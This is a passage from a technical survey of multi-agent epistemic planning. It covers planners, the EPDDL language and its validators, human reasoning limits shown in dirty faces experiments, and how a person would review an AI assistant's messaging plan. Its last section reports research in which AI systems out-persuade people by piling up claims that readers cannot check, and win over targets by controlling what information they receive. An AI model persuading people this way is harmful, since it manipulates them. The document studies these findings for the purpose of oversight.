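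A full-state planner can handle common knowledge and beliefs about other agents' beliefs, nested to any depth, but it is slow. According to Fabiano, in 2019 such planning was only possible for plans much shorter than those in classical planning, so most other planners limited the nesting of beliefs. He also sketched a way to model announcements whose effect depends on whether the listener trusts the speaker, which would cover some of the sceptical hearers in the previous section.

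Later work has concentrated on heuristics, which estimate how far a state is from the goal so that the planner can try promising states first. *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* (2025) gets these estimates from graph neural networks, which suit the task because an epistemic state is itself a graph of worlds and arrows. A bad estimate can slow the search or lead to a longer plan, but the planner still applies the real actions and tests the real goal before it returns a plan, so a reviewer need not worry that the estimates are learned.

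### Turning beliefs into facts

*E-PDDL* contrasts EFP with RP-MEP, a planner by Muise and colleagues that converts the task into a classical planning problem. RP-MEP treats every belief up to a fixed depth as an ordinary fact. "$a$ believes $p$" becomes one yes-or-no entry in a list, and "$a$ believes that $b$ doesn't believe $p$" becomes another. A classical planner can then search for a plan without any special handling of beliefs.

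For the running example, a list of depth 2 is enough, because each of the goal's four clauses is a single entry or the negation of one. The list gets longer with the depth. A belief of depth $k$ can be about any belief of depth $k-1$ or its negation, and any of $n$ agents can hold it. With $m$ facts and a limit of depth $d$, a straightforward encoding has

$$m\,\bigl(1 + 2n + (2n)^2 + \dots + (2n)^d\bigr)$$

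entries. For two agents, one fact and depth 2, that makes 21. For ten agents and twenty facts, there are 8,420 entries at depth 2 and 168,420 at depth 3. But the list stays the same length however long the plan is, so checking a plan on it is as easy as in classical planning.

Such a list can't represent common knowledge, which has no fixed depth. It also can't fully capture the example of the letter about the meeting. After watching $a$ open the letter, $b$ knows that $a$ knows whether the meeting is off, but doesn't know which answer $a$ has read. In both this situation and one where $b$ thinks $a$ may not have read the letter, $b$ neither believes nor rules out that $a$ believes $p$, and the same goes for $\neg p$. All the depth-2 entries for $b$'s beliefs about $a$'s beliefs are therefore identical, so the planner can't distinguish the two situations. A modeler can add an entry for "$a$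 knows whether $p$", but only if they realise in advance that the plan will need it.

Action effects also need more care than with the product update, which works out what every agent believes after an action. *E-PDDL* criticises the input language PDKB-PDDL for requiring a valid description to state all of an action's effects explicitly. For a private message to $a$, these include that $a$ now believes that it believes $p$, and that $a$ still believes that $b$ doesn't believe $p$. If the description omits one, the classical planner will find a plan that is correct for the description but not necessarily for the intended problem.

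### Limiting the depth of reasoning

Instead of replacing epistemic states with lists, a planner can keep the states but make them correct only up to a certain depth. Bolander and colleagues took this route in *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning*, whose contractions an earlier section described. Their algorithm works in rounds:

1. Set the bound $b$ to the modal depth of the goal.
2. Search through the plans in order of length. After every action, shrink the state to the smallest one that is still correct up to the current bound.
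3. If shrinking has lost information, subtract the depth of each later action's conditions from the bound. Abandon a branch when its bound falls below the depth of the goal.
4. If the round ends without a plan, start again with a larger $b$.

Every plan that the algorithm returns solves the original task, because the planner evaluates a formula only where the state is still accurate enough for it. However, the approximation can make the algorithm miss some plans.

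Bolander and colleagues also prove how large a bound is sufficient. If there is a plan with at most $u$ steps, the goal has depth $o$, and the actions' conditions have depth at most $c$, then a search with the bound

$$b = cu + o$$

finds a plan. For a ten-step plan with conditions of depth 1 and a goal of depth 2, a bound of 12 is enough. If all the conditions are about plain facts, as in the running example, $c$ is 0 and the goal's own depth suffices for plans of any length.

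One version of the algorithm stores the states it has visited. Only finitely many states can be told apart up to a given depth, so each round must end. The version that Bolander and colleagues implemented doesn't store states, and as written, a round can go on forever if some action about plain facts is always applicable. In that case, the search never reaches a plan that needs a larger bound.

The number of states can be finite but very large. With two agents, one fact and no conditions on the arrows, there are 2 states that differ at depth 0, 32 at depth 1, and $2^{65}$ at depth 2, which is more than 36 quintillion. The bound on the worst-case running time grows in the same way, as a tower of $b + 1$ exponentials, but a search for a short plan visits only a tiny part of these states.

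The experiments compare the algorithm with a search that uses ordinary bisimulation contractions. On standard problems such as Coin in the Box, the algorithm was consistently faster. Both searches usually generated about the same number of states, so Bolander and colleagues attribute the speedup to the algorithm's smaller states.

They also designed a problem called Switches to show the method at its best. Agent $a_0$ has to turn on $n$ switches in a control room, and a different agent has to supervise each switch. Only $a_0$ and the switch's supervisor notice when a switch is turned on, and everybody else believes nothing has happened. The agents can also tell each other which switches are on, although the goal doesn't require it.

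| Switches | Agents | Depth of the goal | Shortest plan | Depth-bounded search | Ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 0 | 8 steps | 16 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | 9 steps | 3 minutes | no result after 30 minutes |

The goal concerns only facts, so the new algorithm starts with a bound of 0. At that bound, every state shrinks to a single world, and the algorithm can't use the actions for talking because their conditions are about knowledge. The ordinary search keeps the agents' beliefs and can still try those actions. The new algorithm therefore has two advantages in the comparison, smaller states and fewer actions, and it isn't clear how much each contributes.

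A nine-step plan is short, but the planner probably spends much of its search trying the switches in different orders, because it doesn't detect when two orders lead to the same state. Eight switches can be ordered in 40,320 ways and nine in 362,880. A model checker given one finished plan for nine switches only has to carry out nine updates. The limits of today's planners are therefore no reason to think that a nine-step or even a fifty-step plan is too long to check.

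### Can one tool check another tool's plan?

Classical planners share an input language, PDDL, and an independent program for checking their plans, VAL. VAL's download page (King's College London, *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*) lists a 2003 workshop paper on its use in the International Planning Competition. Epistemic planning had no common equivalent for a long time. In 2017, the organisers of a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, hoped for an extension of PDDL, a shared collection of test problems and perhaps a competition. Burigana and Fabiano (2022) still found that planners were hard to compare because they used either a language made for one kind of task or no language at all.

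Two proposed languages have almost the same name. *E-PDDL*, from 2021, was meant to serve planners as different as EFP and RP-MEP. The newer EPDDL covers all of dynamic epistemic logic, and *The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language* (Burigana and Fabiano, 2026) gives its official definition. An EPDDL task has a problem and a domain, as in PDDL, plus a library of action types, such as public announcements or semi-private sensing. The library specifies which agents notice what, so someone adding another private announcement doesn't have to define its events and arrows again. It also lets a planner's developers specify exactly which kinds of action the planner supports.

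The plank toolkit reads EPDDL files and turns them into a simpler format for planners. It also contains a basic planner and a validator, which is the closest counterpart to VAL. The organisers of the first International Epistemic Planning Competition, held in Dublin in the summer of 2026, announced that they would use this validator to test the competitors' plans. They gave correctness the most weight in the scoring, ahead of the number of tasks a planner can handle and its speed. Planners that don't use dynamic epistemic logic could also enter if they translated the tasks themselves. DEPTH, a planner by Halim Djerroud, took second place, according to the French university UVSQ's announcement, *DEPTH récompensé lors de la première International Epistemic Planning Competition (IEPC 2026)*.

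One tool can now check another's plan, as long as both start from the same EPDDL task. This is especially useful for planners that simplify beliefs. A plan from a compiled task may work only because the task leaves out an effect, and the validator can catch the error by running the plan on the full state.

The competition's format represents a plan as a list of action names, so the validator cannot receive a conditional plan, which has branches. A planner that finds no plan writes "null", whether it has proved that none exists or has given up. The validator confirms a plan by running it, so it cannot confirm a "null" answer this way.

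Two tools can also disagree about a plan without either having a bug. If a message leaves $b$ with no world it considers possible, a tool that requires consistent beliefs rejects the plan, while one that uses the plain product update may accept it. A reviewer has to find out which rule each tool follows before comparing their answers. Agreement between two tools is weaker evidence if both rely on plank to read the task, because a mistake in that step would affect both. A reviewer could get a more independent check by encoding the task separately for a model checker such as SMCDEL.

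No validator can tell whether the task describes the right situation. In an example from Burigana and Fabiano's guideline, a robot arm has to rearrange four blocks in three columns. With complete information, a four-step plan works, and its first step takes block 2 off block 1. In the next version, the arm sees the table only from above, so block 1 is hidden and could be under any of the other three blocks. The same plan passes if the task marks only the true arrangement as designated. But if the task marks all three arrangements that the arm considers possible, the plan fails at the first step, because in two of them block 2 isn't on block 1.

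## Do people reason as these models assume?

An EPDDL task specifies who notices each event but not how well those people reason. The product update treats all of them as perfect reasoners. If a plan depends on Ann drawing a conclusion from Bob's silence, the check assumes she will draw it.

### Four assumptions about the people in a plan

- They draw every logical consequence of what they know. The truth condition for $K_a$ guarantees this, because whatever follows from a formula is true at every world where the formula is. Anyone who knows the rules of chess therefore "knows" whether White can force a win, which nobody has worked out. This assumption is called logical omniscience.
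- They reason to any depth. A belief about a belief about a belief costs them no more effort than a belief about the weather.
- They forget nothing. Once an agent has ruled out a world, no update brings it back.
- They agree on how everybody perceives each kind of event. When $a$ hears privately that the meeting is off, $b$ doesn't notice, but $a$ knows exactly what $b$ fails to notice. A modeler can add events for mistakes about who noticed what, but then everyone has to agree on the larger set of events.

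Van de Pol and colleagues use these models to describe human reasoning. They acknowledge that logical omniscience and perfect insight into one's own beliefs are idealisations, but argue that the models are still plausible to some extent.

### Three muddy children

The muddy children puzzle, the one about dirty faces from the section on persuasion, relies on all four assumptions. There are again three muddy children, $a$, $b$ and $c$, who can see the others' faces but not their own. This time the children answer for themselves. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether they know if they are muddy themselves, and they all answer at the same time.

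We write a world as three letters, M for muddy and C for clean, in the order $a$, $b$, $c$. The actual world is MMM.

| Event | Worlds removed | Worlds left |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | none | all eight |
| The father's announcement | CCC | seven |
| Round 1: all say "I don't know" | MCC, CMC, CCM | MMC, MCM, CMM, MMM |
| Round 2: all say "I don't know" | MMC, MCM, CMM | MMM |

Round 1 rules out MCC because $a$ would have seen two clean faces and known the answer. Round 2 rules out MMC because $a$ would have had to choose between MMC and CMC, and CMC was already ruled out. In round 3, all three children say that they are muddy.

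The father's announcement removes the world CCC. Each child can see two muddy faces and so already knows that CCC is not the actual world. The announcement still matters because at MMM, $a$ considers CMM possible, where $b$ considers CCM possible, where $c$ considers CCC possible. Without the announcement, every child would be unsure at every world whether they were muddy, and "I don't know" would never remove a world.

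Before round 3, child $a$ reasons: "Suppose I'm clean. Then $b$ sees mud only on $c$. After round 1, $b$ would have realised that $c$ must have seen another muddy face, and would have known the answer in round 2. But $b$ didn't know, so I'm muddy." To reach this conclusion, $a$ has to work out what $b$ would have concluded about $c$, remember the answers from round 1, and be certain that the others heard the father and made no mistakes.

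Now suppose that only $c$ is muddy. Child $c$ sees two clean faces and should know at once that it is muddy, but fails to infer this and says "I don't know". Child $a$ sees that $b$ is clean and $c$ is muddy, so $a$ considers CCM and MCM possible. Child $a$ assumes that $c$ would have known at CCM, so $a$ rules it out and announces in round 2 that $a$ is muddy. Child $b$ does the same, so both clean children now believe that they are muddy, even though they reasoned correctly.

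A formal check does not reveal this. The precondition of $c$'s "I don't know" is false at CCM, so the check covers only the case in which $c$ answers correctly.

If $b$ and $c$ are muddy and $c$ alone makes a mistake in round 2, $b$ says "I'm muddy" and $c$ says "I don't know". No world fits both answers, because both children would have known at CMM and neither would have known at MMM. The model therefore leaves $a$ with no possible world, whereas a real child would have to guess who had made the mistake.

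When all three children are muddy, a mistake in reasoning is harder to notice, because "I don't know" is the right answer in rounds 1 and 2, and a child who isn't following at all gives the same answer.

### The puzzle played for money

Economists call the puzzle the dirty faces game and use it to measure how many steps of reasoning people manage. A player who sees no dirty faces needs one step, a player who sees one dirty face needs two steps, and so on.

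Weber (2001), in *Behavior and Learning in the “Dirty Faces” Game*, tested students from Caltech and the University of California, Los Angeles, in groups of two or three. In each round, every player either claims to have a dirty face or waits, and the game ends as soon as somebody claims. A correct claim earns money, a false one loses more than a correct one earns, and waiting to the end earns nothing. In pairs, 87% of responses were right when one face was dirty, but when both were dirty, only 53% were right in the second round. Caltech selects students who are good at this kind of puzzle, so most people would probably do worse.

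In Weber's game, a correct claim earned the same payoff in every round, so a player who had worked out the answer lost nothing by waiting, and a partner could not safely conclude anything from the wait. Bayer and Chan (2007) corrected this flaw in *The Dirty Faces Game Revisited* by shrinking the payoffs by a fifth every round.

In the experiment described in Chan's *Iterative Rationality in the Dirty Faces Game* (2007), 90 students in Adelaide played fourteen games each, 42 of them in pairs and 48 in groups of three. Each face was dirty with probability 2/3. In the first round, a correct claim earned one Australian dollar and a false one cost four, so a blind guess lost 67 cents on average. When one step of reasoning was needed, 94% of players in pairs and 92% in groups of three followed the theory. When two steps were needed, 62% and 52% did. Only the larger groups could need three steps,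 and 55% of players followed the theory in those cases.

The last figure is misleading because it includes players who had made no mistake when somebody else's claim ended the game, even if they had not yet reached the hard step. Bayer and Chan also calculated success rates excluding games that another player had cut short. Bayer and Renou (2016), in *Logical Omniscience at the Laboratory*, compare these stricter rates with those from their own experiment, in which 249 participants each played with three computers.

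| Experiment | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayer and Chan, groups of three, Weber's payoffs | 87% | 11% | 5% | – |
| Bayer and Chan, groups of three, shrinking payoffs | 92% | 40% | 19% | – |
| Bayer and Renou, one person and three computers | 99% | 75% | 44% | 40% |

Bayer and Renou told their participants that the computers always gave the logically correct answer. Everyone wore a red or a white hat, and the possible answers were "red", "white" and "I cannot possibly know". Most mistakes came at the last step, where "I cannot possibly know" stops being correct. In the two-step puzzles, 91% were still right after the first answer but only 75% after the second. Bayer and Renou ignore the earlier answers in their main analysis because a confused participant can also answer "I cannot possibly know".

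Success hardly falls from three steps to four, and largely the same people solved both kinds of puzzle. *The Dirty Faces Game Revisited* similarly finds that when two or more steps are necessary, people either reason through all of them or fail. Some people seem to discover the principle while others don't, which doesn't look like a fixed limit on depth that people run into one level at a time.

Solving the same puzzle a second time raised the chance of success by 9 to 15 percentage points, even for participants who were never told whether they had been right. Participants who saw only one puzzle did worst. Their results are more relevant to most plans, because people involved in a plan usually face the situation only once.

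### Poor reasoning or doubt about others?

A player who fails to claim may have missed the inference, or may have seen it but doubted that the partner was reasoning at all. We can use Chan's payoffs to calculate how much doubt would justify not claiming.

Suppose you see that your partner is dirty, and your partner waits in round 1. Let $q$ be the probability that your partner doesn't reason and simply always waits. If you are dirty, your partner waits in any case. If you are clean, your partner waits only with probability $q$. So

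$$P(\text{you are dirty} \mid \text{your partner waited}) = \frac{\frac{2}{3}}{\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3}q} = \frac{2}{2 + q}.$$

A false claim loses four times what a correct one gains, so claiming is worthwhile only if this probability is above 0.8, which requires $q$ to be below 1/2. If you think your partner is more likely than not to be lost, you should keep waiting, however well you reason yourself, whereas a check that assumes perfect reasoners predicts that you will claim.

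Researchers disagree about how much of the failure comes from such doubts. Chan found that success at two steps was significantly lower in groups of three than in pairs, while group size made no difference at one step, where nobody has to rely on anyone else. Doubt could explain this, since a third player is another person who may get it wrong, but a three-player game is also more complicated. Bayer and Renou attribute much of the gap between their success rates and those in earlier experiments to doubts about other people, but the experiments had different rules.

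Grehl and Tutić (2015), in *Experimental Evidence on Iterated Reasoning in Games*, made the more direct comparison by having 269 participants play both with other people and with an algorithm. The participants knew that the algorithm reasoned correctly, on the assumption that they did too. Grehl and Tutić conclude that doubts about the other players explained none of the failures, and they rate people's own ability lower than earlier studies did. By contrast, Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, used a new method to separate limited ability from doubts about other players. They conclude that for at least 60% of their participants, departures from the theory do not come from limited ability.

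Who is right may not matter to someone reviewing a plan, because the plan fails whether a person can't see the inference or doubts the others. But the fix differs, since the first person needs to be told the conclusion and the second needs a reason to trust the others.

### Nested beliefs in stories

Psychologists who test nested beliefs with stories have found that people can follow many more levels. Kinderman, Dunbar and Bentall (1998) told adults short stories about social situations and asked what one character thought that another believed, and so on. People did well up to about four levels and made many more errors at the fifth. O'Grady and colleagues (2015) found that adults could follow at least seven levels, and that this may be easier when they watch people interact than when they hear a description of who thinks what.

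These tasks leave less for people to work out themselves than the dirty faces game does. In a story, the listener is told who believes what and has to keep the characters apart. In the game, nobody mentions any beliefs. The player has to imagine being another player who sees a different set of faces, work out what that player would have done, and compare this with what that player actually did. The number of levels of "believes that" therefore doesn't determine how hard an inference is for a person.

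People can behave differently in the same game depending on how they are asked to play it. Lin (2025), in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*, had some participants play the dirty faces game one round at a time, while others chose in advance the round in which they would claim to have a dirty face, if any. The two versions are equivalent in standard theory, but behaviour differed significantly between them.

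Lin's explanation begins with players who choose at random. In a game with two rounds, a player who tosses a coin in each round waits in round 1 half the time. A player who picks at random from "claim in round 1", "claim in round 2" and "never claim" waits in round 1 two thirds of the time. A wait is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning in the second case, which affects what more thoughtful players should conclude from it. An epistemic action represents what people learn from an event, but not whether they decide step by step or choose a whole plan beforehand.

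### The argument from everyday life

People reason about each other's minds every day, apparently without trouble, yet many cognitive scientists believe that computational models of this ability are intractable. Van de Pol and colleagues analyse a model of it that is almost the same as plan verification. An observer sees an initial situation and a series of actions, and then has to judge whether a statement about somebody's beliefs is true, as in the Sally–Ann test.

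They start from the tractable-cognition thesis, which says that people have limited resources and can only do what takes a realistic amount of time. They adopt a more precise version, which says that a plausible theory of a mental ability must describe a problem that is fixed-parameter tractable for features that are small in practice. The general problem is PSPACE-hard, as an earlier section showed, so people can't be solving all of it. Either people solve only restricted cases, such as those with few actions and few events per action, or they do something the general model doesn't describe, such as using rules of thumb that sometimes give the wrong answer.

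The experiments suggest that restricting plans to cases that are easy to check does not ensure that people can do the reasoning involved. The dirty faces game with three players has eight worlds and a handful of public announcements, so it is among the easiest kinds of plan to check. A computer solves it instantly, but most players in Bayer and Chan's groups of three failed as soon as they needed two steps of reasoning. Tractability is at best a necessary condition for what people can do. The number of worlds indicates how much work it takes to check a plan, but it is a poor guide to how hard the plan is for people to carry out.

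### The people in the plan and the person who reviews it

Suppose a plan needs three people to each make a two-step inference. If each succeeds with probability 0.75, as in Bayer and Renou's experiment, and their successes are independent, the plan works 42% of the time. With three-step inferences and a probability of 0.44, it works less than 9% of the time. These rates come mostly from students solving an abstract puzzle for money, so they don't predict how often people in an office or a family would succeed. But they show that a plan can pass the check and still be more likely to fail than to succeed.

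Often a planner can replace an inference with a message, as in Anne's phone call to Bob about the key.

Assuming perfect reasoners does less harm when the goal is to keep somebody from knowing something. If a perfect reasoner in the daughter's position couldn't work out that her father has the present, the real daughter can't either, though she might guess. The check may therefore reject a plan that would have kept the secret, whereas for goals that require knowledge it may accept a plan that would fail. This holds only if nobody's mistakes change the events themselves. Child $c$'s wrong answer changed what the other children heard, so the check no longer applied after that.

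A human reviewer has the same limits as the people in the plan. Software can evaluate the formula, but the reviewer has to judge whether it expresses the right goal. If the check fails, the reviewer also has to understand an explanation such as "Blücher thinks it possible that Wellington thinks it possible that ...".

Reviewers may also underestimate the people they are reviewing. In the widely used level-$k$ model of strategic reasoning, a player at level $k$ assumes that everyone else is at level $k-1$ or below. Experiments rarely find levels above 3, according to Grehl and Tutić. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2022) designed an experiment to detect behaviour that this model leaves out, such as when players believe their opponent reasons more deeply than they do. A reviewer in that position may realise that they are missing something but be unable to say what.

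Writing down the worlds and crossing them out round by round, as in the muddy children table, helps because each line then takes only one step of reasoning.

### Models of limited reasoners

One can represent a fallible person without a new logic. In the muddy children puzzle, we can split $c$'s answer "I don't know" into two events that the other children can't tell apart. Either $c$ can't know, or $c$ could have known but missed it. If only $c$ is muddy and slips in round 1, $a$ still considers both CCM and MCM possible, and so remains unsure instead of reaching a false conclusion. The check stays fast because the action is separable. This corrects what the others can conclude from $c$'s answer, but the model still wrongly describes $c$ as knowing the answer and merely failing to give it.

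Another approach is to limit depth, as Bolander and colleagues do in their depth-bounded planner. In one of their examples, $p$ is true at every world in a chain $b$ steps long. A planner that reasons only to depth $b$ can replace the chain with a single world that leads back to itself, where $p$ is common knowledge, so it treats enough levels of knowledge as common knowledge. A general who reasons this way might attack after a few confirmations, when a perfect reasoner never would. However, the limit applies to the agent that makes the plan, and everybody in the plan still reasons perfectly up to that depth. Checking a plan for Ann, who reasons to depth 1, and Bob, who reasons to depth 3, would require a separate limit for each.

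Logics of awareness address logical omniscience itself. Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi discuss them in *Reasoning about Knowledge*. They add an operator $A_a\varphi$ for "$a$ is aware of $\varphi$", which can also mean that $a$ has worked $\varphi$ out, and define explicit knowledge as

$$X_a\varphi = K_a\varphi \wedge A_a\varphi.$$

An agent can then explicitly know $p$ and "if $p$ then $q$" without explicitly knowing $q$. Checking a plan would mean replacing $K_a$ with $X_a$ wherever an agent has to act on what it knows. The extra test is only a lookup in a list of the formulas each agent is aware of. But somebody has to supply that list and specify how each action changes it. For the muddy children, this means deciding in advance which child will draw the inference in which round, and their earlier answers of "I don't know" don't help with that decision.

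## What does this mean for reviewing AI plans that work through people?

The theory applies in the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote the plan. AI systems, however, can talk to a great many people at once. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public, and it measures how persuasive such conversations are.

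### How well AI systems persuade

In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to an AI system or a human persuader without knowing which, and then rated the proposal again. The table shows the average shift in points, compared with the shift among people who chatted with an AI about something non-political.

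| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random lay people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The debaters included four world champions. Forty-three of the debaters later spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

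The AI's lead over these coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Without the limit, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. The limit also cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The total number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were inaccurate.

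In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Most of this effect had faded five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among people who answered a follow-up survey, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. But a plan that needs someone to act the same day doesn't depend on a lasting change of mind. A more serious limit is that the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so the results may not apply to colleagues who know each other.

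### Persuading without finding out what people believe

Persuasion of this kind needn't involve a plan about anyone's beliefs. The game MindGames is designed to test "planning theory of mind", the ability to work out what someone believes and wants and use that to change what they do.

A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. The target lacks four of the nine pieces of information about the proposals. If it learns the right two, it chooses the persuader's proposal, but if it learns everything, it chooses a different one. So the plan relies on the target not knowing certain things, even if every message is true. Which two work depends on what the target already knows and values. The persuader can see this in half of the games and has to ask in the other half.

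In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) had people and language models try to persuade a simple program that always chose the best option according to its own values and information. When the persuader could see the program's values and information, OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded in 78% of games and people in 22%. When these were hidden, people succeeded in 29%, and o1-preview did no better than chance. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models also struggled.

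Those models are now old. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, repeated the test with o3, a model from April 2025, and added human targets. Some of these people played with values the researchers assigned them, and others played with their own.

| Target | Persuader | Success, target's knowledge and values visible | Success, both hidden |
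|---|---|---|---|
| Program | people | 22% | 29% |
| Program | o3 | 65% | 6% |
| Person with assigned values | people | 35% | 34% |
| Person with assigned values | o3 | 66% | 51% |
| Person with own values | people | 54% | 37% |
| Person with own values | o3 | 94% | 43% |

Against the program, o3 failed whenever it had to find out what the target knew. Against people it did well without finding out. When playing people with assigned values and hidden information, it asked 0.4 questions per game and stated 4.4 facts, while human persuaders asked 1.6 questions and stated 1.9 facts. This fits with what Hackenburg and colleagues found about the number of claims. (The figures for human targets come from small samples, and the 94% from only 18 games.)

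An effective plan may contain no assumptions about what people believe, which leaves a reviewer little to check formally. "Tell them a lot of favourable things" is one such plan.

### Keeping track of who knows what

Other plans do depend on tracking people's knowledge, and language models have been less reliable with these. In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) gave nine models 1,400 muddy children puzzles with ten agents each. In the ordinary version, everyone sees everyone but themselves. If $m$ children are muddy and it is common knowledge that at least $q$ are, the muddy children find out that they are muddy in round $m - q + 1$. A model can therefore use this formula without tracking anyone's knowledge. Most models did well at this version, even when the story was about gymnasts waiting to hear who had reached a final.

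In the harder version, each agent sees only a random selection of the others, and the formula no longer applies. Accuracy fell sharply for all the models in the main comparison, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. A conventional program that eliminates possible worlds one by one solves all of these puzzles. The puzzles use only public announcements, so they don't show how well the models would do with private messages or lies.

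*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can also act on what others know. It puts two or more agents in a simulated household where each can enter only some of the rooms and send only a few messages. One goal is that a bowl is on the table, a cabinet is open, and agent 0 knows that agent 1 knows that the bowl is on the table. Agent 1 is in the room with the table and can send agent 0 two messages.

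To verify that such a task has a solution, a compiler turns it into a classical planning problem:

1. It creates a yes-or-no fact for each piece of knowledge, such as "1 knows" and "0 knows that 1 knows".
2. It adds an action for observing. If the bowl is on the table, this action makes "1 knows" true.
3. It adds actions for informing, which are possible only when "1 knows" is true. One makes "0 knows" true and another makes "0 knows that 1 knows" true. Each uses up one of agent 1's two messages.
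4. It replaces the "knows" part of the goal with the new facts.

An ordinary planner then searches for a plan, and if it finds one, the task has a solution. RP-MEP, the planner that turns beliefs into facts, works the same way and has the same weakness, that the facts have no built-in connection. In the example plan, agent 1 sends one message about the bowl and another saying that it knows about the bowl. With the product update, one message would be enough, because an agent who hears the news directly from agent 1 also learns that agent 1 knows it.

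Juneja and colleagues count a task as solved if its physical goals are met at the end. They score the "knows" goals separately, by asking the agents afterwards about each other's knowledge. The table gives average success over three attempts.

| Model | Standard tasks solved | Standard questions right | Hard tasks solved | Hard questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
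| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

No model solved any hard task in all three attempts. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can report what their partners know but can't reliably use it. The results on the hard tasks support this, but on the standard tasks both Gemini models did better at acting than at answering. Scores on the hard tasks are also low partly by design, because the program that generated those tasks worked mostly from examples that a few current models had failed, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v3.2. For the last three models in the table, missing runs count as failures. The scores may not hold for the newer models released since.

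Of the 40 failures the researchers examined, 37 came from poor coordination of knowledge. In one, only agent 0 knew which cabinet a picture frame belonged on, and it spent fifteen turns on other jobs before mentioning it. By then agent 1 had guessed the location, agent 2 had put the frame on the wrong cabinet, and no agent had a message left to arrange a correction.

### Reviewing a three-message plan

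The following example is invented. Its logic comes from the theory in the earlier sections, but using that theory to oversee an AI assistant is an inference, as is the advice drawn from it.

Two teams, North and South, share a database and have to move to a new system on Monday at nine. If only one of them moves, their records will stop matching. Both teams are ready, and each knows this about itself but not about the other. An AI assistant knows that both are ready and proposes three private messages:

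1. To North: "South is ready."
2. To South: "North is ready."
3. To North: "South knows that you are ready."

Let $n$ mean that North is ready and $s$ that South is. The assistant states its goal as

$$K_N s \wedge K_S n \wedge K_N K_S n \wedge K_S K_N s,$$

so each team should know that the other is ready, and know that the other knows this about it. The reviewer adds what the plan must not cause. Neither team may end up with contradictory beliefs, and neither may wrongly believe that the other is still in the dark:

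$$\neg K_N \bot \wedge \neg K_S \bot \wedge \neg K_N \neg K_S n \wedge \neg K_S \neg K_N s.$$

The initial state has four worlds, one for each combination of the two teams being ready or not ready. Before the check can start, somebody has to decide what each team thinks when the assistant writes to the other. Suppose first that the team that isn't written to suspects nothing, as in the running example.

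- After message 1, North knows that South is ready. South has noticed nothing and now wrongly believes that North doesn't know.
- After message 2, South knows that North is ready, and North wrongly believes that South doesn't know.
- Message 3 tells North the opposite of what it believes. The update removes the only world that North considered possible, so North ends up like Wellington after Blücher's reply, "believing" everything.

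Suppose instead that each team is unsure whether the assistant has written to the other. The messages have the same events as before, but the team that doesn't receive a message can't tell whether the assistant sent one. All the relations remain equivalence relations, so nobody can acquire a false belief. Message 3 now only removes the possibility that South hasn't heard. The last column shows what happens if the assistant replaces the three messages with an announcement in a joint meeting that both teams are ready.

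| Condition | Teams suspect nothing | Teams think the other may have heard | Joint meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| North knows $s$ | only trivially | yes | yes |
| South knows $n$ | yes | yes | yes |
| North knows that South knows $n$ | only trivially | yes | yes |
| South knows that North knows $s$ | no | no | yes |
| Both teams' beliefs are consistent | no | yes | yes |
| Neither team thinks the other is in the dark | no | yes | yes |

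The three-message plan fails in both versions because South never learns that North knows. A natural repair is to add a fourth message telling South "North knows that you are ready". Whether the repaired plan works depends on an assumption that the messages don't state. If each team thinks the other may have heard, the plan meets every condition. If they suspect nothing, South too is left with no world it considers possible.

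### What the check leaves open

The difficulty here lies in the assumptions someone has to make before running the check. The complexity results aren't a problem, since three messages with two events each produce at most $4 \cdot 2^3 = 32$ worlds.

| Assumption | How the reviewer could test it |
|---|---|
| Both teams really are ready | read their latest test results |
| Neither team has a firm opinion about the other | ask both team leaders |
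| Each team thinks the other may have heard | find out whether they know that the assistant writes to both |
| Everybody on a team learns what its leader learns | ask a few members |
| The teams read the messages in time and believe them | ask for a reply |
| A team that knows all this will switch | ask what else it is waiting for |

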